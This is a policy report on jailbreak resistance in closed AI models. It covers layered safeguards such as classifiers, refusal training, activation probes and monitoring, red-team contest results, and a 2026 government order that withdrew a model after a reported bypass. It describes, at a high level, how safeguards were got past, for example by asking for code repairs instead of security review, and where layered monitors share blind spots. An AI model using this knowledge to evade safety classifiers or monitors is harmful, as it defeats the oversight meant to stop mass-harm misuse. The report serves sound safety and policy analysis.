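# Jailbreak resistance in closed AI models and what regulators can require

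## How closed models are protected and what a jailbreak is

A closed model is an AI model that people can use only through its developer's service. Users don't get its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces and that make up the model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 are closed. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model.

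Some closed models now have hazardous capabilities, meaning abilities that could seriously help someone cause mass harm. An ability counts as hazardous even if safeguards block access to it. One example is the ability to find unknown flaws in well-defended software and turn them into working attacks. Developers sell such models to the general public on the premise that they can stop users from reaching these abilities. A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a model to give help its safeguards should have blocked, so every jailbreak is a small counterexample to that premise. How much a jailbreak matters depends on what it unlocks, how hard it was to find and how much the attacker could have done without it.

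### Abilities first, refusals afterwards

A model gains its abilities in its main training, a long and expensive run over huge amounts of text. This training does very little to separate harmless knowledge from harmful knowledge, and often the two can't be cleanly separated. Much of the knowledge is dual use, meaning it has both harmless and harmful uses. For example, defenders routinely scan code for flaws, and intruders do the same as a first step. Developers then add safety fine-tuning, which is further training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning changes when the model uses what it has learned but does not remove that knowledge.

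Evidence for that comes from red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system's safeguards with permission to measure or improve them. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that its testers had found jailbreaks in every system they tried, and that the answers they extracted were about as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. If fine-tuning had erased the knowledge, the answers should have been poor. Some jailbreaks do make a model's work worse, a loss that researchers call the jailbreak tax, but the institute was deliberately looking for strong ones. Its result therefore shows that a skilled attacker can recover the knowledge, but not that any lapse in the safeguards would reveal it.

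Research on models' internal activity suggests the same. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety testing, describes experiments in which researchers found a small part of a model's internal activity that governs refusal, and could make the model refuse more or less by changing it. The survey limits this finding to the model families tested and leaves open how deeply safety training reaches in others. Refusal can also weaken without an attacker, and often does when someone trains a finished model further for a specialist field. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) aims to fix this problem.

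The plainest example is a commercial one from June 2026, when Anthropic launched one underlying model under two names. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public with safeguards, and gave a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers Claude Mythos 5, which had the safeguards lifted in some areas. Anthropic described Mythos 5's cybersecurity abilities as the strongest of any model.

### The path of one request

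A user's request to a closed model, such as a request for help with software security, passes through several deployment controls, which are all the measures a developer puts around a finished model to prevent misuse. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) both call this arrangement "defense in depth", because no single control is reliable and the developer depends on the combination.

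The first safeguard is control over accounts. Developers can ban users or give different users different models. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra refuses a wider range of cyber requests from accounts that the company rates as higher risk, and only a limited group can use it for the most advanced security work. These controls depend on knowing who is using an account, and developers often don't know. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, lists threats that include hijacked accounts of trusted users and trusted users who go beyond their approved work. Anthropic conceded in June 2026 that it could not reliably verify a user's nationality in real time.

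Next, a safety classifier, a separate and usually smaller AI system, checks the request for dangerous material and blocks it if it finds any. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes one way to build these classifiers. The company listed which classes of content to allow and which to forbid, for example allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. It then had its model Claude generate many examples of each class, varied their language and style, and trained the classifiers on the result. At launch, when a classifier flagged a request to Fable 5, the service passed it to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told the user so, rather than automatically refusing.

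Classifiers miss some harmful requests, sometimes because a user has disguised them, and block some harmless ones. Blocking harmless requests is hard to avoid when a request is dual-use, meaning it could serve a harmless or harmful purpose, because the classifier has only the wording to work from. Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four groups: prohibited uses, such as ransomware; high-risk dual use, such as writing exploits; low-risk dual use, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find; and benign work, such as debugging. It deliberately blocks many low-risk dual-use requests as a safety margin, accepting the loss of some probably harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones get through. Developers can adjust this margin. For example, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists a later change to Fable 5's biology safeguards that substantially reduced false alarms.

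If the request gets past the classifier, the model may still refuse. But refusal is a trained tendency, and it sometimes fails. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in September 2026, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of that gap probably comes from the test, because OpenAI's fixed attack sets consist of prompts designed to break earlier models.

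An output classifier then checks the answer. It can catch a harmful reply to an innocent-looking question, but it too evaluates mainly the text it is given, so a harmless-looking piece of a harmful project may pass. In Anthropic's 2025 automated test, adding input and output classifiers to Claude 3.5 Sonnet cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%.

Monitoring continues after the user has the answer. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and models of similar capability for 30 days, partly to find attacks that run across many requests. Slower, more powerful classifiers can review old conversations, as they did under the safeguards plan Anthropic described in May 2025. The company can use what they find to ban an account or retrain a classifier, but it can't recall the answer. A patient user can also divide a harmful project into permissible steps and spread them over sessions,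 accounts and products, a threat OpenAI names explicitly. The same user can take some of the steps to another company's model, where the first company can't monitor them.

Stacking controls helps only to the extent that they fail on different requests. If three controls each miss one attack in ten and their misses are unrelated, one attack in a thousand gets through all three. If the same disguised attacks get past all three, the rate is still one in ten. OpenAI therefore trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers.

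Almost none of this applies to open-weight models. Whoever holds the weights can switch off the classifiers, and the UK AI Security Institute notes that basic techniques cheaply remove trained-in refusals as well. The developer has no accounts to ban or logs to review, and can't patch a weakness in copies on other people's machines. But a closed model with neglected safeguards may be no harder to break. In the institute's tests, some closed systems were broken about as quickly as open-weight ones.

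### One-off lapses, narrow jailbreaks and universal jailbreaks

A lapse is a single answer to a harmful question that the model should have refused, and the same wording may fail on the next try or the next question. A narrow jailbreak more reliably unlocks one specific behaviour. Anthropic distinguishes narrow jailbreaks that reach something harmful from minor ones, which only get into the safety margin and yield help that was probably harmless. A universal jailbreak is a single method that works across a wide range of blocked requests.

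Definitions differ on how many harmful requests a jailbreak must work on to count as universal. In Anthropic's 2025 contest, a method had to draw detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. The company's May 2025 safeguards plan refers to the majority of questions within a domain. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from a research nonprofit that prices attacks on closed models, requires success on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The UK AI Security Institute requires success across a range of malicious requests and gives no number. A method that drew answers to eight out of ten questions would therefore be universal under FAR.AI's definition but fail Anthropic's contest. A report that testers found no universal jailbreak means little unless the reader knows which definition they used.

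The distinction matters because most ways of causing mass harm involve many steps. Someone trying to make a biological weapon needs help with many different problems, and needs more help when something goes wrong. OpenAI says it is less worried about a single response getting past one layer of protection, because it hypothesizes that an attacker would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over several steps.

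Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a security firm's public record of safety tests, put the chance of breaking Gemini 4 Neon's safeguards on biological misuse within one attempt at 6.2% in November 2026. Suppose a project has ten steps and every attempt has that chance, independently of the others. As a rough estimate, the attacker would need an average of about 16 attempts per step, or 160 in all, and monitors could notice each failure. With a dependable universal jailbreak, the total might be close to ten. An attacker who relies on lapses is probably worse off than this estimate suggests, because 6.2% is an average and the safeguards never break on some requests. The attacker also can't easily tell a good answer from a bad one. Participants in Anthropic's 2025 public trial of its classifiers had an automatic grader for that, but an attacker outside a contest would have to follow the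 instructions to find out whether they work.

This reasoning applies less well to software attacks. A single answer that reveals an unknown critical flaw in a widely used program could be dangerous on its own, even if the method that produced it is narrow. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks allows a higher rating in such a case. Its four criteria are breadth, how easily an attacker can obtain the technique, how much effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack, and uplift, which is what the model adds beyond other available tools. In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed its own rating system, as Ferreira reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (2026).

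### Lacking an ability, refusing to use it, and keeping it out of reach

People who call a model safe may be making any of three claims, and each needs its own test.

| Claim | What would test it |
|---|---|
| The model lacks the ability | Experts try to draw the ability out with all safeguards off |
| The model refuses to use it | Testers put harmful requests, plain and disguised, to the model alone |
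| Users cannot reach it | Red-teamers attack the whole service, including accounts, classifiers and monitoring |

A claim can be true of a service but false of the model behind it. *Redeploying Fable 5* contrasts Mythos 5's hacking skills with Fable 5, which it says provides "no such unique offensive capabilities" because its safeguards are strong. That may well be true of what users can get from the service, but it is false of the model, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model. Published scores can cause similar confusion. OpenAI ran the jailbreak tests in Astra's system card without the production safeguards, so the results measure the model's refusals but not what users can get from the service. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which introduced a safety index in December, compares refusals by the model with blocks by the service, and this is the right comparison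 to ask for.

Even a finding that a model lacks an ability is provisional. The UK AI Security Institute raised a leading model's score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly ten percentage points just by improving the model's instructions and tools.

A closed model offered through a service and an open-weight model that is free to download can have the same abilities and identical safety fine-tuning. As released, they would then refuse the same requests. A rule that treats closed models as safer than open-weight ones can therefore only rest on the claim that users of the closed model cannot reach its dangerous abilities.

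The companies' own rules have this structure too. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as the company described it in 2025, permits the release of a more dangerous model if safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. OpenAI judged that Astra had reached "Critical", a threshold for cyber ability in its Preparedness Framework, and released it because it considered the safeguards sufficient. Both companies accept that a model may have a dangerous ability and base its release on whether safeguards keep that ability out of users' reach. The US order that took Fable 5 offline in June 2026 was also based on reach, since it followed a report of a way past the safeguards. A developer can argue that its safeguards are sufficient in a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer must keep the safety case up to date, because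 one new jailbreak can invalidate it even if the model hasn't changed.

A claim that a model resists jailbreaks can quickly become outdated, and people disagree about how to respond. Some think enough layers of safeguards can make jailbreaks so slow and costly that developers catch attackers before they do serious harm. The sharpest critics of this view would assume that someone will jailbreak every released model, and would decide whether to release a model based on what it could do without safeguards. Others want to keep dangerous knowledge out of models so that jailbreaks can't expose it. A fourth group would have the law target people who misuse models rather than the models themselves.

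## The June 2026 order that took Claude Fable 5 offline

After learning of a way to bypass Claude Fable 5's safeguards, the US government made Anthropic withdraw the model in June 2026, three days after its release. It stayed offline for almost three weeks. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Fortune magazine's reconstruction of the episode, Washington had never before explicitly intervened to limit the release of a leading AI model. Much of the argument since has been about whether the bypass gave anyone anything dangerous, and both sides sound more confident than the public evidence justifies.

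### Three days on sale

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June alongside Mythos 5, a less restricted version of the same model. In the month before the release, it had doubled the number of people working on the model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), testers from the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic itself spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. At launch, the company warned that people would eventually find jailbreaks, because nobody knows how to make a model fully resistant.

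Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's early figure that at least 95% of sessions ran entirely on Fable 5, with no requests passed to the older Opus 4.8. But some users saw the safeguards mainly as a nuisance. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* recounts that security workers joked online that the model wouldn't do basic defensive tasks.

Within days, someone known online as Pliny the Liberator, who has a record of breaking AI safeguards, claimed to have "liberated" Fable 5 and posted screenshots of answers on cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. Anthropic disputed the claim in comments reported in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, saying that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. In its view, Pliny had worn down the model's own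 refusals, a weakness of nearly all language models, but hadn't defeated the separate classifiers. The security technologist Schneier (2026) nevertheless wrote in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that the restriction on cyberattacks "was bypassed within days".

Part of this disagreement is over what "jailbreak" means. If a jailbreak is anything that makes a model answer what it should refuse, Pliny may well have found one. Anthropic was counting only methods that get past the classifiers and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. Anthropic was also judging its own safeguards, and outsiders can't check the result from screenshots.

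### From Amazon's report to the shutdown

While testing Fable 5 in launch week, Amazon's researchers found the bypass that set off the shutdown, and the company told Anthropic. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and supplies much of its cloud computing. On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the bypass to White House officials during a call about something else, and they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. According to Herrera and Nolan's sources, Jassy told Bessent about the bypass but also stressed a concern about the cyber abilities of all the leading models, including those of other companies. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five more companies, which it does not name, called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

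Accounts of what happened on Friday 12 June conflict. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic described a call at 1 p.m. that gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" and giving no further details. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote the next day that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source close to the company denied that it had refused to resolve the issue. Anthropic was telling officials that the bypass was simple and that people could get the same results from other models, which the officials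 may have heard as a refusal.

In a letter that reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m., Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barred the company from giving foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including its own foreign staff, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence. Anthropic had no quick way to tell which users were foreign, so it cut off everyone. Willison (2026), a software developer who was querying Fable 5 about once a minute that evening, recorded the first failure at 9:59 p.m. Eastern time.

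The worldwide shutdown was apparently deliberate rather than an accident of drafting. According to a US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Amodei called Lutnick that night after realising that the order effectively meant taking the models offline, and Lutnick answered that this was the goal.

### What Amazon's researchers got from the model

Outsiders know the Amazon report mainly through Anthropic and through Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security. Anthropic gave her the report and asked for her opinion. She told The Atlantic, in a passage that Willison quotes, that Anthropic was not paying her for it. She sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee and once helped negotiate exemptions for defensive security work in an international export control agreement.

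In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris explains that the researchers gave three Claude models open-source code with publicly known flaws, and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris argues that this was not a bypass, because defenders find, fix and test flaws this way every day.

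Anthropic called it a bypass and reported that in one case the model produced code showing how someone could exploit a flaw. The two descriptions may well refer to the same output, since a natural way to test a repair is to try to trigger the original flaw. Anthropic still considered the bypass minor because it believed the researchers had only got into the safety margin.

The classifier deliberately blocks a margin of probably harmless requests, which also limits what a small jailbreak can reach. A user who gets slightly past the classifier reaches only behaviour that Anthropic would have been fairly happy to allow. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a much larger margin than it gave any earlier model.

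Simply counting bypasses penalises cautious developers. A developer that leaves a larger safety margin nominally forbids more harmless behaviour, which creates more "jailbreaks" to find. If Anthropic had let Fable 5 review code for simple flaws, Amazon's researchers would have had much less to report, but the model would have been no safer.

To support its classification of the Amazon result, Anthropic gave the same tasks to weaker models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 all identified the same flaws as Fable 5. Every model tested could also produce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models. If anyone can download a model that does this work, stopping Fable 5 from doing it provides very little protection.

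More than 80 security executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, sided with Anthropic in an open letter. They argued that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". The signers' expertise gives the letter some weight, but it doesn't independently confirm what Amazon found, because by Moussouris's account they hadn't read the report. The blogger thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, had seen nobody claim that Moussouris was lying or mistaken about the report's contents. This is some evidence that Moussouris described it accurately, since Amazon and the government both knew what was in it.

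The comparison with weaker models, however, covers only the flaws in Amazon's report, which were either already public or planted for the test. Weak models could be expected to find many of those. Mythos 5 stands out on hard targets, such as well-tested software with undiscovered flaws. If the same technique had worked on code like that, Fable 5 might have given an attacker something that Kimi K2.7 could not. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but tests on easy targets could hardly have exposed any, and its post describes no tests on harder ones.

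The exploit code also doesn't fit easily within the safety margin. Anthropic classes exploit development as high-risk dual use, which Fable 5 is supposed to block, and concedes that attackers can sometimes build an exploit after seeing how a flaw was repaired. Its argument that the bypass was minor therefore depends on how little the output added to what other models offer, not on the type of task. That argument is convincing for the flaws in the report, but it is still unknown whether it holds for everything the technique could have reached.

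### The government's reasons

Lutnick cited two legal powers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation under which the department can tell a company it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that its product will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick wrote that officials feared this would happen with Anthropic's models, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company didn't comply, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story based on a copy of Lutnick's letter.

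The fear was reasonable, and Mayer Brown accepts that it has a factual basis, given the models' reported offensive abilities. But the order was much broader than the fear. The regulation concerns a short list of countries, while Lutnick applied the ban to every foreign national. Dean Ball, a policy analyst quoted by thezvi, found it "baffling" that an administration willing to sell advanced AI chips to China would keep Britain from using the best American models.

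Lawyers also doubted that using a model over the internet counts as an export. The Commerce Department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Fable 5 users receive the model's answers but not its weights. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the department might reply that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities by collecting huge numbers of its answers and training on them, but its own rules on comparable cases count against that argument. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order stood on "very shaky legal ground". An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn it.

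Officials gave reporters reasons that weren't in the letter, and the best of them explains why the government singled out Anthropic. One official told Axios that other companies' models don't surpass the bar that Mythos set, and that any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration, so that the government could first make sure its own defences were strong enough. If Fable 5 really was the only public model with such abilities behind its safeguards, a flaw in those safeguards mattered more than the same flaw in a weaker model's. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models doesn't rebut this, because it concerns what the flaw let through in one test.

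Officials also complained about Anthropic's attitude. One told Axios that the company knew someone could jailbreak the model, released it anyway and "took the wrong fork" at every decision. Another blamed its "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Sacks accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety after lobbying for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon. The charge of inconsistency has some merit, but Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times beforehand and says officials explicitly approved it.

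Trust between Anthropic and the administration had broken down before Fable 5 came out. The White House said Anthropic had given an organisation abroad with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party access to Mythos, and the administration had threatened export controls over it a couple of weeks earlier. A source close to Anthropic said the company promptly cut off a global telecommunications firm when the government asked. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before the launch. The Amazon report may therefore have been the occasion for a step that part of the government already wanted to take. Anthropic says officials never mentioned Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak.

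Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department bureau responsible for export controls, defended the order before a House committee in July. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks, S&P Global (2026) reported. When members asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). A US official had earlier told Axios that the government ran its own tests. Neither official described the results. If officials first heard of the bypass on Thursday, they had about a day to test it before Lutnick's letter went out.

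Officials' accounts leave a good deal unexplained. Lutnick didn't specify which military-intelligence uses the models would serve. The jailbreak doesn't easily explain the ban on Mythos 5 either, because Anthropic had already lifted many of that model's cyber safeguards for the vetted organisations using it. Suspicion about who those organisations were would explain the ban better, but Lutnick's letter, as reported, doesn't give that reason. Soon after the order, Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* called on the department to publish the nature of the threat, the steps that would remove it and how likely other models were to share the weakness.

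Some of the criticism came from people who want more regulation of AI. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, told CyberScoop that restricting exports of the most advanced models may sometimes be justified, but only under a transparent process with consistent standards. Anthropic took much the same position, and said that a statute should give the government the power to block unsafe releases.

### The new classifier and the terms of return

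The US official told Axios that Anthropic's engineers went to Washington to show that they had already solved the problem and were only making final adjustments. CAISI and the National Security Agency judged the changes insufficient and asked for more. On 26 June Lutnick let certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 again. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Lutnick wrote on X that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The word "approve" is striking because Trump's 2 June executive order on AI set up only a voluntary process.

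The main technical change was a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. Anthropic gave no figure for variations on that technique. Blocked requests still go to Opus 4.8, which can find the same flaws, according to Anthropic's own tests. So if Anthropic was right that the bypass exposed no unusual capability, the new classifier prevents almost no harm. It is useful only if the technique could have exposed more than Amazon's examples did.

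Anthropic said that the classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how many more. Moussouris had predicted in June that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, and that any attempt would make the model worse at defence. The first prediction looks wrong for the exact technique, and the second was at least partly right. In July, after weeks of complaints about the government's caution, Moussouris criticised developers for "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders".

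Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is hard to reconcile with the official's statement that CAISI rejected the first round of changes, unless CAISI thought the safeguards were strong in general but wanted this particular vulnerability fixed.

In return for the end of the licence requirement, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to tell the government about malicious activity, and to help write standards for later models, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. The company's own list is more detailed. It promised to:

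- give designated government partners early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, so that they can test both abilities and safeguards before a broad release, with Anthropic staff working alongside them;
- investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly, notify the government, and share the new safeguards for independent testing;
- show the government its reports on malicious activity before publishing them, and take part in a federal clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities;
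- set up teams for joint security research and provide computing power for government testing;
- work with the government and other developers on a voluntary security and evaluation standard for the whole industry.

Early testing is probably the most useful of these, because it could move a dispute like this one to before the launch. It wouldn't necessarily prevent the dispute, since government testers had already attacked Fable 5's safeguards before 9 June. The promise to report jailbreaks also depends on what counts as "significant", and the two sides had disagreed about whether the Amazon bypass did.

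### Any bypass, or only a severe one

Sacks came closest to saying that any bypass of a model this capable justifies withdrawing it. He argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is hard to call anything but serious. Anthropic objected that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt nearly all new releases by the leading developers. It is probably right, since the UK AI Security Institute has found jailbreaks in every system it has tested. Someone could still defend the strict rule for models with Mythos-level abilities, but it would amount to a ban on releasing them to the public, which officials could have imposed on launch day without waiting for Amazon.

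A rule that depends on severity needs a way to measure it. In June developers and governments had no agreed scale, though Anthropic and its partners have since drafted one. Measuring severity also takes time, so someone has to decide whether the model stays online in the meantime. Anthropic spent about two weeks reviewing the Amazon report with the government and others, and still published nothing about harder targets. If a bypass is severe, every hour of access could matter, but a shutdown over a minor one takes a product away from what Anthropic says are hundreds of millions of people, some of them defenders, for no benefit. On 12 June the government wanted the model offline while the two sides assessed the bypass, and Anthropic wanted to keep it running. Neither had shown publicly how far the technique could reach.

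The outcome suggests that officials will tolerate some bypasses. They let Fable 5 return with a remedy for one technique, although Anthropic had said openly that people would find others. But they didn't say how severe a bypass would have to be to prompt another order. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models if their developers don't follow the voluntary process in the June executive order. Based on that statement, a developer's cooperation may matter as much as the severity of the jailbreak.

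## The view that layered safeguards can be strong enough

Developers of closed models don't claim that their safeguards are unbreakable. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* concedes that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences, and the company's June 2026 launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, says that preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible. Anthropic aimed to make the remaining jailbreaks "sufficiently slow and costly" that it could catch them before anyone used them at scale.

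Layered safeguards can prevent harm even though every one of them can fail, if attackers who need many answers usually give up, lose their accounts or find that their jailbreak has stopped working before they finish. This depends on whether finding and using a jailbreak takes longer than noticing and closing it. Some of the best public evidence on how long jailbreaks take to find comes from Anthropic's work on safety classifiers.

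### Training filters from written rules

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are trained on examples that Claude generates from a "constitution", a written list of allowed and forbidden content. One classifier checks requests and the other checks answers. Anthropic rewrites some of the examples in the style of known jailbreaks so that the classifiers learn to recognise forbidden subjects in disguise. It also adds a fixed set of harmless questions from a contractor to reduce false alarms. When a new kind of attack appears, the company can change the constitution, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers.

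In its 2025 study, Anthropic put a prototype of these classifiers around Claude 3.5 Sonnet and offered outsiders up to $15,000 to break it. Over two months, 183 active participants (those who sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times) spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying. Nobody found a single method that drew detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and used too much computing power to be practical.

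Anthropic then built a lighter version. It raised computing costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, an increase too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The evidence for this version came from automated attacks, whose success rate it cut to 4.4%. The study's other best-known result, from 3,000 hours of attacks by people, applies to the earlier version, which was too impractical to use.

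The safeguards did worse in a public challenge in February 2025. For a week, anyone could try to get a guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 people who got past at least one question spent about 3,700 hours and more than 300,000 chats on the challenge. No one got through all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants did so on the sixth and seventh days, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic judged another method borderline because its finder had to adapt it to some questions and supply parts of one answer. The company paid the four a total of $55,000.

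The rules of the challenge favoured the attackers. Anthropic gave them an automatic grader and left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas on a real service it could have retrained them as soon as it noticed a problem. But the top prize was $20,000, announced only on the third day, and a criminal or a hostile government might expect to gain far more. Classifiers of this generation could probably hold off a few hundred motivated people for days without being updated. The developers' case therefore depends heavily on continuing to update them.

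### Cheaper checks on the whole conversation

Anthropic presented a successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, at a machine learning conference in 2026. Its researchers had found that the older system could miss a harmful request scattered through harmless text. It could also miss a harmful answer that looked innocent on its own, because the classifier that checked answers wasn't given the question.

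Such disguises make the model perform worse. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the model's score fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. The size of the gap between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggests that someone could find a disguise that reduces performance even less.

Their remedy was an exchange classifier, which assesses the request and then checks the answer in light of it as the model writes. It cost 50% more to use than the old pair of classifiers. To save money, the researchers had a small classifier screen everything and pass only suspicious exchanges, about 10% of traffic, to a larger one. The small classifier can be set to flag exchanges readily, because a flag leads to a closer check and doesn't block anything by itself.

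The researchers reduced computation even more by using the model's own internal activity. While writing each token (a word or part of a word), a model computes many intermediate values. A linear probe multiplies these values by learned weights and adds the results to score how harmful the exchange looks. Because the model has already computed the values, the probe adds very little work. In the researchers' example, based on Google's open-weight Gemma models, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. During training, the researchers averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens at a time so that one odd word would not trigger it.

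In the final system, a probe monitors all exchanges and sends about 5.5% of them to a separate classifier. The system then decides using a weighted average of the two scores, with slightly more weight on the probe's. The table compares this system with the earlier designs. A jailbreak is high-risk here if it got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

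| System | Computing cost (older pair = 100) | High-risk jailbreaks found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

Red-teamers spent over 1,700 hours attacking the final system, and no attack got it to answer all eight questions in detail comparable to an undefended model's. The system costs about one-fortieth as much to run as the exchange classifier, and in a month-long trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 it flagged one query in 2,000.

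The evidence for the savings is convincing, but the evidence that the final system is also the hardest to break is weaker. Testers found one high-risk jailbreak in 198,000 attempts, and at the previous design's rate they would have found one or two. The claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak also depends on how the term is defined. The study describes universal jailbreaks as methods that consistently work on a majority of questions in a field, and the one high-risk jailbreak got answers to at least six of eight questions. According to a footnote, experts outside the paid contest did find universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers, although this took them substantial effort and automated tools. The published results don't rule out universal jailbreaks for the final version.

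### Why layers need different blind spots

Three layers that each miss 10% of attacks together let through 0.1% if their misses are independent, and 10% if they all miss the same attacks. Real systems fall somewhere between, and even a small overlap lets many more attacks through. If each layer still misses 10% overall, but 1% of attacks defeat every layer and the other misses are independent, about 1.07% of attacks get through, more than ten times the figure for full independence. A fourth layer that misses the same 1% would lower this only to about 1.01%. If 5% of attacks defeat every layer, about 5% get through, however many such layers the developer adds.

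Even these figures overstate the protection, because they treat attacks as random draws. Attackers look for weaknesses that the layers have in common, and once one of them finds such a weakness and shares the method, most later attempts may use it. So a developer gains more from adding a mediocre layer with different weaknesses than from adding another good one of the same kind.

In the 2026 classifier study, researchers compared how the probe and two separate classifiers scored about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming. The probe's scores agreed less with a classifier's than the two classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Combining the probe with one classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers, even though all of them had been trained on the same kind of examples. Signals inside the model apparently reveal some attacks that the text alone does not. But the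 probe and the classifier still share a constitution, and if it omits some danger, both will probably miss it.

The people who test a system can share its designers' blind spots too. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's strategy, recommends keeping the red team separate from the people who build the safeguards, or bringing in outsiders. It also recommends giving testers extra advantages, because a real attacker may put in much more effort than the testers can.

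### Monitoring, patches and verified users

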